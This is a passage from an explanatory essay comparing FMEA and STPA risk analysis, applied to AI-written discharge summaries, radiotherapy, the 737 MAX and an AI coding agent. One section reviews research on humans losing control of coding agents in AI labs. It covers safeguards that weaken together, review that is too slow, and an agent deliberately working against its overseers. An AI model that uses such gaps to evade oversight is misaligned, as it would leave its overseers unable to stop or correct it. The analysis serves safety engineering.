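4. It rates each failure mode for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability. A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice in time.
5. It multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN).
6. It plans changes, starting with the highest numbers, and rates each failure again once the changes are in place.

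Many teams leave out the end of step 6. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues note in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) that published studies usually recommend changes but seldom report whether failures became less common afterwards.

Engineers call the method FMECA when it ranks the failures; the C stands for criticality. The classical version needs no detectability score. For example, *A reliability analysis method for Christmas tree in operating conditions* ranks failures of the valve assembly on top of an oil well by probability and severity only. Hospital teams often rank failures too but still call the method FMEA.

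### The Geneva study

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMECA to discharge summaries written by a language model. Eight experts from several disciplines listed failure modes, drawing on earlier research and brainstorming, and the researchers defined five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, then wrote 36 summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers marked the errors independently, in two rounds. The final list has 14 failure modes.

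The reviewers agreed more in the second round than in the first. Their agreement on which failure modes a summary contained reached "moderate-to-substantial", and their agreement on severity and detectability was good. Moderate and substantial usually mean values between about 0.4 and 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers at that level still disagree fairly often about whether a given error is present. The reviewers in the study rated the method's usability at 79.2 out of 100 and felt confident in their assessments, but their confidence is weak evidence that the assessments were right.

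The sample is too small to show how often rare errors occur. If the model omits something important in 8% of summaries, the chance of seeing no such omission in 36 independent summaries is

0.92^36 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

A failure that never appeared in the study could therefore affect up to about one summary in twelve. The uncertainty is larger than that, because the 36 summaries came from only four patients and were not independent. If none of the four had a drug allergy, even a thousand summaries of their records would not show how often the model omits one. Bednarczyk and colleagues set out to test whether reviewers could apply the scales consistently, and the study is better evidence of that than of the model's safety.

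### Two errors that both score 40

Consider two failures that a hospital team might rate on five-point scales. The ratings are invented for illustration.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary omits a drug allergy | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| A clumsy phrase makes the reader go over a sentence twice | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |

The omitted allergy and the clumsy phrase have the same priority. The omitted allergy is rare, but like other omissions it is hard to spot, and it could kill a patient whose family doctor prescribes the drug. The clumsy phrase appears in many summaries, and busy doctors rarely correct it, but its severity score is only 2. On the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada scale, reproduced in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, that score means trouble without injury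 or extra care.

Multiplying ratings like these is a mistake because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without measuring the distances between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the product of such numbers has no sound mathematical meaning.

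Renumbering the severity scale can change which error ranks as more urgent, even if the levels stay in the same order and the summaries don't change. If levels 1 to 5 become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the omitted allergy scores 16 × 2 × 4 = 128 and the clumsy phrase still scores 40. If the levels become 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 instead, the allergy scores 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 and the clumsy phrase scores 4 × 5 × 4 = 80, so the clumsy phrase ranks as more urgent.

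Different combinations of ratings also often produce the same score. Three five-point scales allow 125 combinations but only 30 different RPNs, and six of the combinations give 40. Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different RPNs. Shebl and colleagues add that a one-point change in a rating can change the RPN by very different amounts. Ratings of 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both give 192, but raising the severity, the first rating, by one point adds 64 to the first score and only 24 to the second.

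Actual rates would make the choice much easier. Suppose the model omits an important allergy in one summary in 1,000 and writes a clumsy phrase in half of them, and the hospital doctor misses half of the errors of each kind. Out of 10,000 summaries, five would reach family doctors without the allergy and 2,500 with an awkward sentence. Almost any doctor would fix the allergy problem first.

### Putting severity first

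Some newer versions of the method avoid the multiplication. In 2019 the US and German car industries introduced Action Priority, a look-up table that sorts failure modes into high, medium and low priority. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detectability. A team must act on a high-priority failure and should act on a medium one.

*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared this table with the RPN. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated 63 radiotherapy failure modes on ten-point scales. The older method selected every failure in the top quarter by RPN, plus any other with a severity of at least 8. The newer one selected every failure with high or medium priority. Because the physicists often disagreed, Rangel and colleagues combined the scores in three ways.

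| Scores used | Selected by the older method | Selected by Action Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all raters | 24 | 8 |
| Highest score that any rater gave | 30 | 38 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detectability | 30 | 7 |

Rangel and colleagues prefer Action Priority, which they found easier to apply and less affected by differences between raters. The table gives some reason to doubt the second finding, since the number of failures Action Priority selected ranged from 7 to 38. The older method looks steadier partly because it selects the top quarter of the 63 failures, which is always about 16.

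A method that puts severity first can still leave out a severe failure. With the scores in the bottom row, Action Priority left out two failures with a severity of 9: a collision between the machine and a patient, and a planning system's failure to recalculate the radiation settings after a change in the treatment. The older method included both, but it included the planning failure only because of its separate rule about severity. For discharge summaries, the simplest protection would be a similar rule requiring someone to examine every failure with the top severity score, however rare or easy to detect it seems.

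The US Department of Veterans Affairs had already made a different change in 2001. Its version for health care uses four-point scales and considers detectability only when a failure seems to need action. But *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, published in 2026, still used an RPN of 100 as the threshold for choosing which failures to examine further.

### Two teams, one process

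A method for ranking failures should give similar results when different competent people use it. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested this at an English hospital trust. Two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, nurse and pharmacist, separately analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high, so staff have to monitor blood levels. The teams had the same instructions, ten-point scales, and start and end points. Each met four times for 90 minutes and agreed its scores by discussion.

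The two teams mapped the process similarly, one with eight main steps and the other with ten, but they identified mostly different failures. Each team found 50, and only 17 appeared on both lists, so about two-thirds of the failures each team found were missing from the other's analysis. The teams also gave different risk priority numbers (RPNs) to all 17 shared failures.

| Shared failure | RPN, team 1 | RPN, team 2 |
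|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient receives the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Drug out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| Nurse gives a dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor does not check the blood results | 168 | 280 |

Team 2 scored nearly everything higher and, more importantly, the two teams ranked the failures differently. Shebl's figures for the 17 shared failures give a rank correlation of about 0.4, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The teams still differed when detectability was left out of the score.

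Setting a threshold makes the disagreement worse. At 168, team 1 would have had to deal with three failures and team 2 with 34. At 200, team 1 would have had none. The teams proposed 65 recommendations between them and shared nine. For the five worst failures on each list, the only shared recommendation was to educate staff.

The teams' make-up probably explains part of this difference. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while team 2, with four pharmacists, included a pharmacy review twice in its map. Shebl's study compared only two teams, so it can't show how large the difference would typically be, but it does show that having senior staff from each profession was not enough to prevent it.

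Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with the trust's own incident reports. The trust had recorded 22 relevant incidents over three years, and 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven concerned doses that patients never received, which neither team had thought of. A consultant who read the analysis noted that it also left out checking for allergies. Staff report only a small share of incidents, so the database is a poor guide to how often each failure happens, but it is enough to show that both teams missed a kind of failure that does occur.

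Later studies have mostly tested an easier task, in which raters score a list of failures that somebody has already written. The most favourable result comes from *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, in which two groups, one with full training in the method and one with a shortened version, gave significantly different RPNs for only 5% of the failures. Significance tests can miss real differences when there are few raters, but agreement was still much better than Shebl found.

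Other results are less encouraging. Before discussion, team members at a UK cancer centre differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale for half of the 34 failure modes they rated (*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*). In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, individual raters' highest RPNs ranged from 90 to 420. Averaging hides this spread. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, individual scores reached 320, but the highest average across all raters was 142.

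Some of this disagreement is avoidable. In Ontario, scores moved closer together after the physicists rewrote vague failure modes as concrete scenarios, which fits the improvement between the two rounds in Geneva. But the Geneva reviewers worked from one shared list, and nobody there tested whether a second panel of eight would have come up with the same 14 failure modes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

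Risk ratings often depend on the assumption that a person will respond as expected when something goes wrong. Such an assumption failed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. On both flights, a control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time.

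Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS acting when it should not as "major" in normal flight, two levels below the worst rating, "catastrophic". Under US guidance, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. In choosing its rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unintended movement within seconds and counteract it with their ordinary controls, but the pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

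This rating came from a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what would happen if a function misbehaved, whatever the cause. The rating affects how closely they study the causes. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that, because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to do an FMEA of this failure. They also concluded that a more severe rating should have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

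The US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had checked its assumption about pilots. In simulator tests, Boeing had moved the aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor. On a real flight, that fault would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had much more to deal with than the test pilots did. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and considered the result catastrophic. On the Indonesian flight, the crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

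An FMEA might well have drawn attention to the single sensor. It might not have corrected the assumption about pilots, because the analysts could have built the same assumption into their severity or detectability scores. FMEA also traces the effects of one failure at a time, so analysts can easily overlook a fault that both causes a hazard and distracts the people who are meant to control it. CSIRO similarly warns that the method can't detect complex failures of a whole system, which are the main subject of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covered in the next section.

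The doctor who signs a discharge summary has a role much like the pilots'. A team may rate an omission as easy to detect because a doctor checks every summary. But a long, disordered patient record could make the model more likely to leave something out and would also make the summary harder for the doctor to check. A team that rates occurrence and detectability separately, each for an average patient, would miss this connection.

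### How a score can fall while the risk stays the same

The rating team also decides what counts as one failure. Suppose it replaces "omits a drug allergy" with three entries, for penicillin, aspirin and all other drugs. Each is rarer than the original, so its occurrence rating might fall from 2 to 1 and its RPN from 40 to 20. If the hospital acts only on scores of 30 or more, the problem drops off its list, although the model omits as many allergies as before. Analysts of car braking systems can similarly lower a rating by dividing motorway driving into narrow situations.

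Steps that are too large cause a different problem. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) treats an entire AI model as one step in the clinical process, with three possible causes of a wrong prediction: a hardware failure, an unstable model or improper input. This is a practical way to fit AI into an analysis that a hospital already has. But if a summariser were one step whose only failure mode was "wrong output", an omitted allergy and a clumsy phrase would get the same rating, and nobody could tell from it which one to work on.

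Where the map ends affects the severity score. If it ends when the hospital doctor signs, an omitted allergy leads only to an incomplete document, which might deserve a severity of 2 and an RPN of 16. If it continues to the pharmacy, the omission leads to an allergic reaction. Teams can have honest reasons for drawing an awkward boundary. Both of Shebl's teams left out patients with kidney disease, who need special doses. Yet all 13 respondents to the survey Shebl used to choose the topic had agreed that prescribing antibiotics in kidney failure, especially the two antibiotics under study, carried a risk of harm.

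The occurrence score depends on whether the team counts failures per note or per sentence. The major omissions that Asgari and colleagues counted in AI-written consultation notes come to 64 per 100 notes, but only 0.58% of the sentences in the transcripts. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* gives the worst occurrence score to anything above 5%, so the omissions get that score only if they are counted per note. With that count, a vendor could halve the omissions and still get the worst score. The scale that Shebl's teams used also left the unit unclear, because it referred to failures per "event" without specifying whether an event was a patient, a prescription or a dose.

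Detectability is probably the easiest score to lower, because a team can lower it by naming a check that already exists. If the team writes "doctor reviews every summary" and changes detectability from 4 to 2, the RPN for the omitted allergy drops from 40 to 20. A sample worksheet from VMIA, the public insurer of the Australian state of Victoria, has a similar weakness. It scores a nurse entering the wrong dose into a drug pump at 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detectability. The RPN is only 30, and the recommended action is "None". The detectability score is based on software that rejects doses outside a permitted range, but this software would not catch a wrong dose within the range.

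The Ontario physicists handled this better by rating detectability with only the standard checks in place, so they could see how much an extra quality check on each patient's treatment contributed. A hospital could likewise rate its summaries as if no doctor read them, then measure how many planted errors doctors catch. Measuring this seems worthwhile because the physicists disagreed more about detectability than about severity or occurrence, even after discussion.

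### Ranking work and certifying safety

Defenders of FMEA reply that it is meant to help decide which problems to work on first, and that nobody should treat a low score as proof of safety. A hospital can't fix everything at once, so even a rough ranking may be better than none. Rangel and colleagues also point to studies in which FMEA improved safety culture and exposed weak points that staff then dealt with.

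The experience of a Finnish children's hospital supports part of this reply. Färlin-Helin and colleagues describe eight analyses by teams of three to six people. Most teams met twice, and together they found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. One team decided to replace the glass bottles used for pasteurising breast milk with another type, which it expected to help with four of the five failures it had found. The teams spent two to four hours on each process. But their lists were short enough that they could plan an action for nearly every failure, so the RPNs had little influence on what they did.

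The reply is much weaker as a defence of the ranking, because that is the part Shebl's teams could not reproduce. Team 1 ranked unchecked blood results among the most urgent problems, while team 2 put late doses and wrong infusion rates at the top. Two hospitals that followed those lists would have spent their money differently for no good reason. Organisations also use low ratings to end an inquiry, as the "None" on VMIA's worksheet and Boeing's "major" rating show.

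Another objection is that the analysis takes a lot of staff time. Each of Shebl's teams spent 42 staff hours in meetings alone, and in the Finnish hospital seven of the 19 proposed analyses never happened because the participants had no time. If a team spends much of a meeting agreeing whether a severity is 6 or 7, it would do better to use that time to look for failures it has missed.

Shebl and colleagues recommend keeping the joint mapping of the process, adding evidence from audits and incident reports, and never relying on FMEA alone. They thought it impractical to collect objective data on every failure. That is true on a hospital ward, where staff might have to watch for months to see a rare mistake, but software is easier to test. A hospital could run its model on 299 records that each contain a drug allergy. If the allergy appears in every summary, the hospital can be 95% confident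 that the model omits fewer than 1% of allergies in records of that kind.

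## Control-structure analysis of an AI coding agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the commands that people and software give one another. Its basic unit is the unsafe control action, a command that leads to a hazard because a person or program gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late. Unlike the failure modes in an FMEA, unsafe control actions are not scored.

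### The four steps

Suppose a company lets an AI agent change the code of its payment service, the software that charges customers' cards. The agent writes the code and automatic tests check it. A human approver decides whether a new version may go live. An operations team then installs the release and watches the service. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides the analysis of such a system into four steps:

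1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through each command and find the situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios that could cause unsafe commands, or could stop safe ones from taking effect.

In the first step, the company might list three losses: customers lose money, customers can't pay, and strangers obtain card data. It then describes the system states that could lead to these losses.

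| Hazard | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| H1: The live service charges a wrong amount, or charges twice | Customers lose money |
| H2: The live service rejects or delays valid payments | Customers can't pay |
| H3: People with no right to card data can read it | Strangers obtain card data |

Leveson and Thomas advise teams to start with no more than about ten hazards and to leave individual components out of them. "The agent writes faulty code" is a possible cause of all three hazards, so it belongs in a later step. A team that started with faulty code could easily overlook a double charge that happens when the code does what its author intended. Each hazard can be reversed to give a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that the service must charge each customer the right amount once.

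The second step produces a diagram, which a table can summarise.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Give the agent a task; approve or reject a release | The agent's code and explanation; test results |
| Agent | Change the code; start the tests | Test results |
| Operations team | Install an approved release; go back to the previous version | Error counts and alerts from the live service |

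The tests provide feedback but give no commands. Every controller also has a process model, its set of beliefs about what it controls. For example, the approver believes that the code she read is the code that will go live. An arrow in the diagram means only that a way to send the command exists, not that anyone obeys it.

The drawing can reveal a problem before the analysis goes further. In this company, no feedback goes from the live service to the approver. She could approve a bad release every week and find out only if the operations team happened to tell her.

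### "Approve release" in four unsafe forms

In the third step, the team examines each command in turn. For "approve release", it might find the following unsafe control actions.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The approver doesn't approve a correction while the live service is charging customers twice | H1 |
| Given | The approver approves a release that can charge a customer twice if the bank replies late | H1 |
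| Too early, too late or out of order | The approver approves a release before the tests have finished on its final version | H1, H2, H3 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval stays in force after the agent has changed the code again | H1, H2, H3 |

The first row shows why a stricter approver isn't always safer. If the company told her to refuse whenever she was in doubt, she would approve fewer bad releases but also delay more urgent corrections.

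The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time. The last row is therefore empty if approval is a single click that installs the release at once, but it matters if approval is a permission that the operations team can use later. The team could also treat "withdraw approval" as a separate command and ask what happens if nobody gives it in time. Leveson and Thomas maintain that the four types cover every way in which a command can be unsafe, but somebody still has to identify the specific dangers of each type.

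Each entry must describe the real situation, whatever the controller believes about it. The team can't tell what to prevent from an entry like "The approver approves a release that she wrongly thinks is safe". Her mistaken belief is a cause, and the team looks for causes in step 4.

The team can now turn unsafe control actions into safety requirements. The last two rows give one requirement, and the second row gives another:

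- An approval must apply only to the exact version that the approver reviewed and that the tests have finished checking. Any later change must cancel it.
- The approver must not approve a change to the way the service sends charges until a test has shown that a late reply from the bank can't cause a second charge.

The company can enforce the first requirement in its release software. The second is harder to enforce because someone has to recognise which changes affect charging.

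Leveson and Thomas say analysts must keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists. The company can't delete the second row just because the operations team would notice double charges and restore the previous version. An FMEA team could use the same argument to lower a detectability score. An STPA team can also take the operations team into account when deciding which problems to fix first, but the unsafe command stays on the list for others to see.

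### A double charge with no failed component

In the fourth step, the team looks for causes. One scenario for the second row begins when customers complain that the checkout page hangs. The approver asks the agent to make the service try again if the bank hasn't replied within five seconds.

1. The agent writes code that does exactly this.
2. The automatic tests use a simulated bank that replies at once. The new code passes them all.
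3. The approver checks that the code matches the task, sees the test results and approves the release, as her procedure requires.
4. The operations team installs it and watches the number of failed payments, which falls.
5. On a busy evening the real bank takes eight seconds to reply. The service sends a second charge after five seconds, and the bank accepts both.

The customer pays twice, and no alarm goes off because neither payment failed. The agent, the tests, the approver and the operations team all did what they were supposed to do. The design is at fault because nobody specified how the service should interpret a late reply, the simulated bank never replies late, and the operations team counts failed payments but not duplicates.

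A good FMEA team could also find this problem if someone listed a late reply as a failure mode and traced its effects. But a team looking for broken parts may well miss an eight-second reply, because it is slow but still arrives. STPA helps the team find this problem more directly by making them ask when approving a change would be unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the parked rental cars moved with their engines off, and the devices disabled them as designed. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

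Step 4 also covers correct commands that don't have the desired effect. Suppose the operations team notices the double charges and restores the previous version. This stops new double charges but doesn't refund the earlier ones, because the bank has already accepted them. Refunds would need a separate command and someone with the authority to give it.

### Three methods applied to a frontier laboratory

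*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a company that develops the most advanced AI models. It examines how the company's staff might lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or stop an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

The researchers reconstructed a generic laboratory from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on their models, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. They assumed that the laboratory already monitored its agents, restricted their access, had people review their code and investigated incidents. They then looked for risks that remained despite these safeguards.

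| Method | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Do the published plans give each safety task an owner and feedback? | Several tasks have no named owner |
| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe, and why? | A correct command can come too late |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Can ordinary variations in people's work combine to cause harm? | Several safeguards can weaken together |

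The STECA analysis found about 50 points where the plans looked incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents didn't name anyone responsible for keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents. They named someone who could allow a model's temporary use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce its use. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the public record and that the companies may well have assigned the tasks internally. But outsiders can't check whether they have, and California law already requires some of this work.

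The researchers used three controllers in the STPA: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. Their table lists seven commands and 22 unsafe control actions. In the unsafe action they discuss most, the oversight team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for a decision, or the warning may have reached it late. The decision to stop the agent is right in both scenarios, so the laboratory would have to shorten its procedure, speed up its warnings or slow the agent down, rather than improve the team's judgement.

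FRAM represents work as a set of linked activities whose quality and timing vary from day to day. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns that could weaken control even when no single part fails. In the first, the same pressures loosen several safeguards at once. Exceptions to the access rules pile up, staff remove alerts that have never caught a problem, and the review rules stay the same while the agents produce more code.

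The payment company shows how much a growing workload can matter. Suppose it has three approvers, each with four hours a day for reviews, or 720 minutes between them. With 24 changes a day, each change gets

720 / 24 = 30 minutes.

If the agent's output grows to 144 changes a day, each gets five minutes of review. Nobody has broken or relaxed a rule, and the company can still truthfully report that a human reviews every change.

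The other three patterns concern what people compare the agent's work with. A new model can replace the old one overnight while the monitoring still suits the old one. Over months, staff can come to judge the agent's new work against its own earlier code and tests. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation alongside its code, so they may check whether the two match without asking whether the change is a good idea. Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment makes this last pattern plausible.

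Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone would not have revealed any of this. Their argument is convincing for the missing owners and the slow decisions, because these are properties of an organisation. But they did not run such tests alongside their analysis, so they can't show how much the two approaches overlap.

Their analysis also can't show whether any of these weaknesses exists at a real company, because it relies on public documents, which describe how a company intends people to work. FRAM is meant for observing how they actually work. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its overseers. The researchers dropped two of their patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

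Better evidence would have to come from the companies' own records. Carlucci and colleagues want to know how long it takes to act on an alert, how many access exceptions exist and how old they are, and how much code the agent writes compared with how much reviewers can check. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

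### Causes of lost control

An earlier paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025), offers a checklist for the fourth step. It considers a person who controls a process that contains AI, and lists ways control could fail at each part of the loop between them.

Some causes lie with the controller. People may react too slowly to a system that works much faster than they do. They may also refuse to switch it off when they know they should, because the business has come to depend on it. Other causes lie in their mistaken beliefs about the AI. They may not know that an update has changed its behaviour, or they may overestimate its abilities and give it work it can't do. A company may also relax its safety rules after a year without accidents, when it has only been lucky.

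Barrett and colleagues add that such weaknesses can build up long before an accident, which often exposes several at once. A company that fixes only the immediate cause leaves the other weaknesses in place. The researchers recommend regular audits and a review whenever the system changes. For the payment company, this would mean checking the tests and approval rules each time it gave the agent a new model, even if the agent's job stayed the same.

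The checklist covers only one simple arrangement, in which a human controls an AI system already in use. It leaves out managers and regulators, groups of agents, and AI that advises the human controller. Barrett and colleagues tried it on one invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI looks for bomb threats in chat messages, and didn't compare STPA with other methods. Sean Fillingham worked on both this paper and the 2026 study, so the two papers' agreement about slow reactions and gradual decline is not independent confirmation.

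### FMEA and STPA on the same system

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson created the theory behind STPA, so her assessment needs independent support. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that people involved in developing STPA had made the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Still, one of those comparisons, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official documents.

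Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had not reviewed those results, did an FMEA from the same documents.

| Hazards found | Number |
|---|---|
| With both methods | 13 |
| Only with FMEA | 8 |
| Only with STPA | 9 |
| Total | 30 |

FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but more than half of the 30 distinct hazards appear on only one list. Using FMEA alone would have missed 30% of the 30 hazards, and using STPA alone would have missed 27%. The researchers concluded that the two methods give similar results, which is true of the totals but not of the specific hazards found.

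The published tables suggest what each method missed. Only the FMEA lists an attacker posing as a sensor and a system that keeps restarting, while only the STPA lists a warning that stops too soon and brakes that come on unnecessarily. The two STPA entries fit the method well, because analysts have to ask whether each command might be given unnecessarily or stopped too early.

The attacker entry also shows how an analysis can identify a severe risk and then rank it last. The FMEA analyst gave it the highest severity but the lowest probability, and its risk priority number of 15 was the lowest of all 21. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers are sometimes misleading.

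Each method had only one analyst, so some of these differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The FMEA analyst had worked on safety-critical systems before, while the STPA analyst had at most five years' experience in the field. The two analyses took about the same time, according to a rough estimate made afterwards.

A larger experiment does not support the claim that STPA takes less effort. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart learned STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident through the failures that could cause it. STPA was the most effective at identifying safety requirements but took the most time. Experienced engineers might be quicker. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) reports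 a similar trade-off. Using STPA with its security version could help analysts find more hazards than a security-focused variant of FMEA, but could also take longer.

The first direct comparison on generative AI is now mostly of historical interest. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image models. They interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then ran each method on three parts of the process: preparing the training data, combining the model with others in a product, and using the product to make art. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

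Both methods uncovered technical problems and also social and ethical ones, which neither was designed to find. The study is less useful for choosing between the methods. The FMEA produced a list of scored failures, while the STPA produced a list of unsafe commands with safety requirements, so the two lists are hard to match. The same person also led all the analyses, so what she learned from one could have influenced the next.

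### The cost of more detail

An STPA can grow quickly. Carlucci and colleagues modelled only seven commands but ended up with about 250 scenarios, or

250 / 7 ≈ 36

for each command. At that rate a company with 50 commands would have to deal with about 1,800. The researchers used a language model to draft the scenarios and then checked them. The list was too detailed to be useful, so they had a second copy of the model sort it into 35 broader types.

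*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares standard STPA with DeepSTPA, a finer version that also models how developers build a machine-learning system and what its parts do in operation. DeepSTPA gave a fuller list of hazards, causes and remedies, but it was more complex and took longer. A payment company could reasonably use standard STPA for the whole service and DeepSTPA only for the code that sends charges.

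*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, not value, as the main limit on wider use of STPA. Language models may reduce that cost. The paper applies STPA to a tool in which a language model carries out STPA, and the hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. Engineers who use such a tool would therefore have to check the tool as well as its results. Carlucci and colleagues warn that help from a language model can also skew which scenarios people consider.

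### Different analysts and different boundaries

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make the analyst's judgements visible so that others can question them. That is an advantage over a score alone. But the two hospital teams in Shebl's study also wrote everything down, and their lists still differed widely. Having two teams apply STPA to the same AI system would show whether STPA gives more consistent results.

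The analyst's most important judgement is where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and advise including the parts that its designers can control to some extent. Organisations that control different parts would therefore draw different boundaries around the same payment agent.

| Who does the analysis | What is inside | What the analysis could miss |
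|---|---|---|
| The agent's vendor | The agent and its settings | An approver with too little time |
| The payment company | The agent, tests, approver and operations team | The same fault at other companies |
| A financial regulator | Many companies and their banks | Details of one company's tests |

Leaving something outside the system boundary doesn't always hide the danger it poses. The bank is outside the payment company's boundary, but analysts have to assume worst-case conditions there, so the analysis still covers a late reply from the bank. Dangers involving people and teams are easier to miss. If a contractor ran the operations team and the company left that team outside the boundary, the analysis would no longer show how long it takes to go back to the previous version.

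Carlucci and colleagues put the boundary of their analysis around the AI developer's organisation, so their six losses are the developer's own, such as lost revenue, lost reputation and lost control over its code. They treat harm to the public as a loss for a larger system, society, and mention the connection where it matters. This keeps the analysis focused on things the developer can change, but it also means a company could follow the method correctly without listing a loss to anyone outside it.

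A company can remove a hazard from the analysis by drawing the boundary narrowly enough to leave out the people who cause it or suffer from it. This has much the same effect as a favourable description under the EU's AI Act, although here there is no score to lower. Rismani and colleagues warn that results can differ drastically with the chosen scope. The best protection is for someone other than the company to define the losses. Leveson and Thomas allow regulations or customers to do this, so a regulator could require every analysis of a payment agent to include "customers lose money".

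### Why a law can't use STPA as a threshold

An STPA produces a list of dangerous commands, their causes and the requirements that would prevent them. It gives no probabilities and no overall rating. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to. That would put a double charge above a slow checkout page, but it wouldn't separate likely double charges from unlikely ones.

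The number of unsafe control actions found is not a reliable measure of risk. A company that found 80 may have a more dangerous system than one that found 20, or it may just have looked harder. A law that put every system with more than 50 in a high-risk tier would reward careless analysis. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because a ranking without data on incidents and workloads would give a false impression of precision.

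Legislators could still use the method once they had decided by other means which systems to regulate. They could require the provider or deployer to carry out an STPA for a fixed set of losses and to name the person who may pause the agent. An authority could also limit one of the operating figures, such as the time between an alert and a response. The right limit would depend on the use. Ten minutes might be acceptable for an agent that edits a company's website, but a payment service could send thousands of wrong charges in that time.

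The payment company's agent may take hundreds of actions before it has a release for anyone to approve, and no team can work through the four steps for each one while the agent waits. The company needs a quicker way to decide which actions should trigger a permission prompt.

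## Rating each action an AI agent takes

The smallest unit rated in practice is a single action, such as one command, file edit or message from an AI agent. A person or a program rates each action just before it takes effect, which can stop a harmful step in a product that looks harmless as a whole.

### The Replit deletion

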